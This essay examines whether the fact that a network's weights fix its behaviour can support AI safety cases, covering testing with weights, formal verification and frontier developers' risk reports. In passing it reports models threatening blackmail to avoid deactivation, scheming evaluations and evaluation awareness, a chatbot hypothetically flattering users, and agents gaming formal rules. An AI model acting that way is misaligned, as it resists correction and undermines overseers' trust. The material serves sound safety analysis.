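Even an agent that never suspects a test can be hard to predict in new conditions. People usually predict each other by attributing beliefs and goals, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far this can work for an AI agent. The paper assumes, in the evaluator's favour, that the agent always chooses what it expects to work best, that the evaluator knows the agent's goal, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where people have observed it.

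The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment A helps one kind with good blood pressure and one kind without. Treatment B helps both kinds with good blood pressure and one kind without. The system therefore learns that B works better on average.

Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. Nobody has seen how the three kinds of patient who normally have poor blood pressure respond to either treatment in this condition. The system may have beliefs about it, but more than one set of beliefs fits everything it has done so far:

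| | Patients helped by A | Patients helped by B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, without the second drug | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, on one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, on another set | 80% | 40% |

The system will choose B under the first set of beliefs and A under the second. Watching it treat another million patients without the second drug would not distinguish the two sets, because both imply exactly the same results for those patients. The rule of three does not cover this kind of uncertainty, which doesn't shrink as the number of observations grows.

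Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an evaluator can rule out a choice. In the simplest case, another choice must do better even if every unobserved case turns out as badly as possible for the prediction. In the example, B helps at least 40% of patients under the new conditions and A helps at least 20%. But the other 60% are unobserved, so A might help as many as 80%, and the evaluator cannot rule it out. Suppose instead that 90% of the observed patients already had good blood pressure, and that B had helped all of these and A only a third. B would then help at least 90% of patients and A at most 40%, so the evaluator could be sure the system would not choose A.

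The paper calls an agent weakly predictable if an evaluator can rule out at least one of its choices, and strongly predictable if only one choice remains. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the excluded choices are the dangerous ones. The paper also proves that an evaluator can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

These limits apply to someone who can only observe the system's behaviour. An evaluator with a copy of the medical system could describe a patient who takes the second drug and see which treatment it chooses. This test requires someone to have thought of the second drug. For an agent with tools, it also requires a simulation that the agent treats like the real thing. Language models may also be less consistent than the ideal agent in the theorem, so inferences from their apparent beliefs may be less reliable than the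 theorem implies.

### What the weights add to testing

An evaluator with the weights can test a network more thoroughly than one limited to the developer's interface. This advantage doesn't depend on premise 3, because the evaluator still runs the network instead of deriving its behaviour some other way.

With the weights, an evaluator can run as many tests as their computers allow, without a developer's permission or limits. They can also read the exact score of every token. If a particular harmful answer has a probability of one in a million, sampling would take about a million runs to produce it once, but the scores give its probability in a single forward pass. Many interfaces don't show these scores, so forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues need more computation when made through them.

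An evaluator who also controls the seed and the order of operations can replay a run exactly, whereas ordinary servers can give different answers to the same request. The evaluator can then go back to any point in the run, change one sentence, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. This makes it easier to include control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 AISI report that criticised many tests of whether models secretly pursue their own aims for relying on anecdotes and having no hypotheses or controls.

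Replaying an agent's behaviour also requires reproducing its environment. OpenAI restarts different models from the same point in real conversations, with identifying details removed. If an agent makes a tool call that the original did not, another language model generates a simulated response. The agent can detect from inconsistencies in these responses that the situation is artificial, so having the weights does not remove the problem of evaluation awareness.

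An evaluator who has the weights can also search for bad inputs using the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. With the last weight of f again set to 3, a search might start at (0.4, 0.5), where the output is 0.3. Raising x2 by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and so does lowering x1 by the same amount. Repeating such steps leads to (0, 1), where the output is 3. But from (0.7, 0.2) the gradient points the other way, and the search ends at (1, 0) with an output of 1. That search would miss the fault, so an evaluator has to start from many different points. Searching is harder with text because a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which token to try.

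A successful search shows that a failure is possible, but gives little idea of how often it will happen. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss failures that do occur. The same is true when people do the searching. In an Anthropic experiment, models threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being deactivated. According to Transformer, the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the share of runs that ended in blackmail does not estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

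Finally, someone with the weights can compare checksums to confirm that the tested file is the one in use. Outside testers often can't do this. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, which evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Even when the file matches, the rest of the system may differ. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Help Net Security reports that when Fable's safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 answers if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it concerns biology. Someone who had tested only the shared model would have no evidence about those answers.

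## Whether the claim can support a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, based on tests, proofs and other findings, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to explain why the evidence is good enough to release a system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Frontier AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have since adopted the idea.

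### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case consists of a claim about a system, evidence for the claim, and an argument for why that evidence is relevant and sufficient. A defeater is a reason to doubt that the argument works. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use Assurance 2.0, a framework for examining the case for a claim, the case against it, and then the doubts that remain.

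Suppose that a factory measures the temperature of a tank with two thermometers. Software scales each reading to a number between 0 and 1, and the six-weight network f computes how far apart the readings are. The machine that receives the result jams if the number is above 1. A small safety case might look like this:

| Part | In the case for f |
|---|---|
| Claim | f never sends the machine a number above 1 |
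| Argument | The scaled readings lie between 0 and 1, the output for such inputs is at most 1, and the factory's file contains the weights used in the proof |
| Evidence | An analysis of the scaling software, two lines of algebra and a comparison of checksums |
| Possible defeaters | A faulty thermometer gets a reading of 5 past the software, a technician installs the version of f whose last weight is 3, or rounding pushes an output above 1 |

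The rounding objection fails because the computer can store 1 exactly, so rounding to the nearest number can't raise a smaller result above 1. The factory has to address the other two objections by checking the inputs and the file.

The statement "its behaviour follows from its weights" belongs in the argument because it connects the algebra, which is about a list of numbers, to what the network in the factory does. But it isn't evidence about f in particular, because it would be just as true of any other network in the factory.

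The statement is also a simplification, since it leaves out rounding, software settings and the outside world. Barrett and colleagues accept that safety cases contain simplifications, which they call "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. They ask for a demonstration that each one is "true enough" for the decision at hand. For f in the factory, the checks on the inputs and the rounding provide this. For an agent that reads live web pages, the simplification leaves out too much of what determines the agent's actions.

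### Why the claim leaves the odds unchanged

Anyone who offers the statement as a reason to trust a network faces the objection that it is equally true of networks nobody should trust. The weights of f fix its outputs, and so do the weights of the version that reaches 3. Bayes' rule makes the objection exact:

odds of safety after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the network is safe ÷ probability of the evidence if it is unsafe).

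Suppose an evaluator thinks a network is 90% likely to be safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. Learning that its weights fix its outputs leaves the odds at 9 to 1, because this is true of safe and unsafe networks alike. But if 95% of safe networks pass a certain test and only 20% of unsafe ones do, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75, to about 43 to 1, or a 98% chance of safety.

A defender could reply that the evaluator has this network's own weights as well as the general statement. Those weights do determine whether the network is safe, at least if "safe" means an exactly defined property of the function it computes, and a logically omniscient reasoner would know the answer at once. A real evaluator has to work it out, and until then, having the weights may give no reason to favour either answer.

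There is a small exception, because some systems keep learning after release and their original weights don't determine their later behaviour. If such systems are more often dangerous, finding out that a system's weights are frozen slightly raises the odds that it is safe. But this is evidence about a design decision that almost every language model evaluators compare would share.

### What the claim can still contribute

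The best replies accept the arithmetic and look for another use for the claim. The most modest reply is that the claim shows there is something to find. Either some prompt of under 1,000 tokens makes a certain string the most probable answer or none does, even if nobody knows which. This is a reason to fund research on verification and interpretability, and it means a developer can't dismiss the question as meaningless. It doesn't help someone who has to decide about a release next week, because such a prompt may exist.

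The claim is more useful as an argument for giving evaluators access to the weights. If the weights determine every exact fact about the function, a developer that keeps them private is withholding the most complete description of it. Evaluators with the weights can also test more thoroughly, though what they learn still depends on how good their search is. Suppose the odds that a network is safe are 9 to 1, and a search finds a fault in half of all unsafe networks and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then raises the odds to 18 to 1. If the search finds a fault in only 1% of unsafe networks, a clean result raises the odds to just 9.1 to 1. A safety case should therefore state how often the search finds faults that researchers have planted, because "independent experts had full access to the weights" could describe either search.

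The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not clearly guarantee access to a model's weights. Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets someone run a model without having a copy of it. The article does not mention weights, so a request for them would have to rely on the phrase about further technical means.

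A developer that certifies its weights is also accountable for the consequences. That accountability can be weak evidence of safety, but a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late for the people harmed. Barrett and colleagues propose a more demanding kind. The person who approves a system would sign a statement that they understand the system well enough for the decision, and would back up the statement by showing that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the case. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

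Someone who can predict a system's behaviour in unfamiliar cases has shown much more understanding of it than someone who has only signed to confirm receiving a file. The team applied the proposal to a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write its product software. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but have not yet tried them on anyone.

The last reply is that the claim becomes evidence once somebody has an efficient method for deriving behaviour from weights, but the evidence that distinguishes a safe network from a faulty one would come from the method. In the factory example, the bound can be proved for f but cannot be proved for the version that reaches 3, so a correct proof rules out the faulty version. The claim contributes the same premise to every such proof, that facts about the file are facts about the network. The proof needs this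 premise to be relevant to the factory, but the premise alone would leave the odds at 9 to 1.

### Correct outputs and harmful outcomes

Even an efficient method needs a specification, an exact statement of the property to derive. Weights determine what a network computes but not which outcomes are harmful. In the factory, f outputs 0 when both thermometers read 0.3 and also when both read 0.95. Suppose the tank bursts at 0.9. The proof that f never exceeds 1 is still correct, and the machine doesn't jam, but the tank bursts. Nothing in the list 1, -1, -1, 1, 1, 1 indicates that the inputs are temperatures or that high ones are dangerous.

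In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) call a difference between a system's intended and specified function a semantic gap. They attribute such gaps to unpredictable surroundings, system complexity, and handing machines decisions that would otherwise call for intuition or ethical judgement. The gap is a serious problem for certification because, as they point out, current regimes expect correct and complete specifications before a system operates.

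Some specifications are nevertheless quite short. In Rueß and Burton's example of automatic emergency braking, braking from any situation in S, a set of situations known to be safe, must leave the car in S. This requirement is exact once somebody has defined S, but a mistake in S could make a correct proof worthless.

Safe behaviour is much harder to specify for a chatbot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then evaluators would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. An easily measured substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a system optimises for it. A chatbot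 could reduce complaints by flattering people it has advised badly.

Language models can translate ordinary rules into formal ones, but the translation can hide a difference in meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on checking agents' plans, finds that the translations usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. For example, a translator might turn "never delete a file without permission" into a rule that some message granting permission must come before each deletion. An agent could then satisfy the formal rule with permission to delete a different file. A verifier would correctly report that the agent had followed the formal rule, creating the kind of false assurance the survey warns about.

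The survey also describes a study in which software intercepted most of an agent's individually unsafe actions, but the agent still did not reliably complete the task safely. If an agent has already taken money from one account, blocking its payment into another may leave the customer worse off. Checking actions one at a time is therefore not enough, and a specification for agents has to cover whole sequences of actions and their effects.

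### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, tried to bring outcomes into the proof. They propose that developers of dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee, and they define a family of approaches, Guaranteed Safe AI, that combines three parts:

| Part | What it supplies | A weak version | A strong version |
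|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What would happen after each possible output | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Which effects are acceptable | A rule in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | A formal rule, written by hand, for a comprehensive safety property |
| Verifier | A check that the system meets the specification in the world model | A standard set of tests | A proof, or a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

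In the factory, the world model would describe how the tank heats up and how thermometers fail. The specification could then require that the tank never reaches 0.9, instead of restricting f's output. A verifier would find that f alone can't ensure this.

The argument for the proposal is partly historical. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit a better theory of engineering with reducing the rate to below 0.4% per decade. They also argue that tests can't support strong guarantees for systems that face clever opponents. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

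The guarantee can come from checking the AI system's outputs instead of analysing its weights. An operator can place a gatekeeper between the system and the world that lets through only actions that a verifier has shown to meet the specification. The guarantee then doesn't depend on how the system produced an action or whether anyone understands it. This avoids deriving behaviour from trillions of weights, but it requires a good enough model of everything the actions affect.

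Errors in that model accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a proof covers n steps and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each one, the specification will hold in the real world with probability at least (1 - ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

### Objections to the proposal

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues that weights are completely intractable to reason about and that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The July 2026 verification competition does not contradict him on general safety properties, since its largest success concerned small changes to images. He also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has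 to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander. Engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed, but had no proof that it would land safely on Mars.

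*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal by arguing that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough if the specification allows anything below 60. Likewise, the range calculation for f gave a limit of 2, which was correct but looser than necessary. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when they differ. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover over the next couple of steps, which is easier than proving that the main system will always be safe.

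This is a good answer for an electrical grid or a cooling system, where engineers understand the physics and can list the dangerous states. Even according to this defence, the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. The expected result is instead many separate applications in narrow areas. This limitation matters because evaluators of frontier models mostly have to judge chatbots and general-purpose agents.

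### From safeguarding AI to verifying software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then its director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had cancelled this plan because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration of the programme's tools.

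In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), his successor, Ammann, says the programme has moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It has also dropped its focus on an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, because timely agreement now looks less likely. It is starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American programme had shown that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, but writing the proofs took too much work for large systems. Ammann hopes that AI can now do most of that work.

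The change makes the programme more practical but moves it further from the question of what a large network will do. Its main targets are programs and machines that AI helps to build. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends formal verification for the infrastructure around AI systems, and accepts that verification can't remove every risk. A verified sandbox could limit what an agent can reach even if nobody can predict what it will try, but the agent could still cause harm through the actions it is allowed to take.

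Ammann's plan also affects the argument about access, because cryptographic methods might let a developer prove that a system has a property without revealing private information about it. A regulator could then check the proof without holding the weights, but would still need assurance that the proof was about the deployed system and that the specification was the right one. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to audit specifications and assumptions.

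### What frontier developers rely on

Published arguments about frontier models rest mainly on observed behaviour, training history and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment.

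None of the eight claims is a mathematical statement about what the weights compute. The report has a separate heading for the weights, but it concerns their security. The report also lists defeaters, or ways the argument could fail, though it doesn't use that term. For example, relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and some misalignment may appear only in circumstances nobody has tried. A proof covering every input would address the second problem, but no such proof exists for a model of this size.

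In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The reason, which the August report had already discussed, was greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company revised its estimate because of something that models had done, even though whatever tendencies the models had were already in their weights.

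For Mythos 5.2, the company again rated the risk as low. According to Help Net Security, it drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. Interpretability research can use the weights directly, but here it was one source among several and did not amount to deriving safe behaviour from the weights.

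Turning such findings into a verdict takes judgement. Mowshowitz says that decisions about risk categories still come down to "vibes" after Anthropic has gathered the data. He agrees with most of these decisions, but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the higher threshold for biological risk. This criticism is fair even if the verdict is right, because outsiders can't tell how strongly a good result supports a claim if the developer doesn't say in advance which result would count against it.

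AISI has produced templates and sketches for safety cases since it made them a research topic in 2024. One is for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks, which requires testing its abilities. Another is for arguing that safeguards would keep a model under control even if it tried to cause harm. An evaluator can make both arguments without deriving the model's behaviour from its weights.

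Feakins and colleagues criticise this line of work, including AISI's, for departing from established practice. They note that one cyber template supports its claim of no risk from new kinds of attack with evidence alone, without explaining why the evidence is enough. They also object more broadly that developers present a finished model as safe because nobody has found a problem with it. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, and tests such as firing birds at them are only one part of the safety case.

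As evidence, a weight file also lacks the reasons that an engine's design documents can give, such as why a part has a certain thickness, because an automatic procedure chose its trillions of values. Feakins and colleagues would therefore want a safety case to cover training decisions and the developer's organisation as well as the finished network. That is sensible, but even a careful process doesn't establish what a particular training run has produced.

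Companies that build products on these models have even less to base a safety case on. Barrett and colleagues found that their fictional robotics company would benefit from having a safety case for the model inside its coding agent, because it could include that case in its own. They report that frontier developers don't currently make such cases available.

### Safety standards for small networks

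Industrial control offers a better setting for the claim, because engineers can often state the dangerous outcomes in degrees or metres. Fink and colleagues point to three recent standards documents that address machine learning in safety-critical systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469. All three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. The recommended work passes through three groups of people:

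1. Functional safety engineers use a risk analysis to set the general safety requirements.
2. Control engineers turn these into concrete limits, such as a range of safe temperatures.
3. Specialists in formal methods translate the limits into properties that a verifier can check.

The groups usually have to repeat the process several times, because they use different concepts and a requirement can change meaning as it passes between them. This is another instance of the specification gap, but one small enough for people to manage.

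Researchers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, applied verification to a neural network that controls a cooling tower. One question was whether the network could ever run the fan within a chosen range of speeds. A verifier can test this by trying to prove that the speed always stays outside that range. A counterexample would show that the network can run the fan within it.

A claim about a single output is easier to support than a claim about the tower over a whole day, because the fan changes the temperature, which becomes part of the network's next input. The longer claim therefore also needs a model of how the tower responds. Engineers often simplify the task by proving safety for a limited number of steps.

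For a controller like this, the claim that its behaviour follows from its weights can help support a safety case, because a verifier can derive the relevant behaviour and engineers can say what would be dangerous. However, Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, doesn't yet consider neural networks for the systems meant to prevent accidents.
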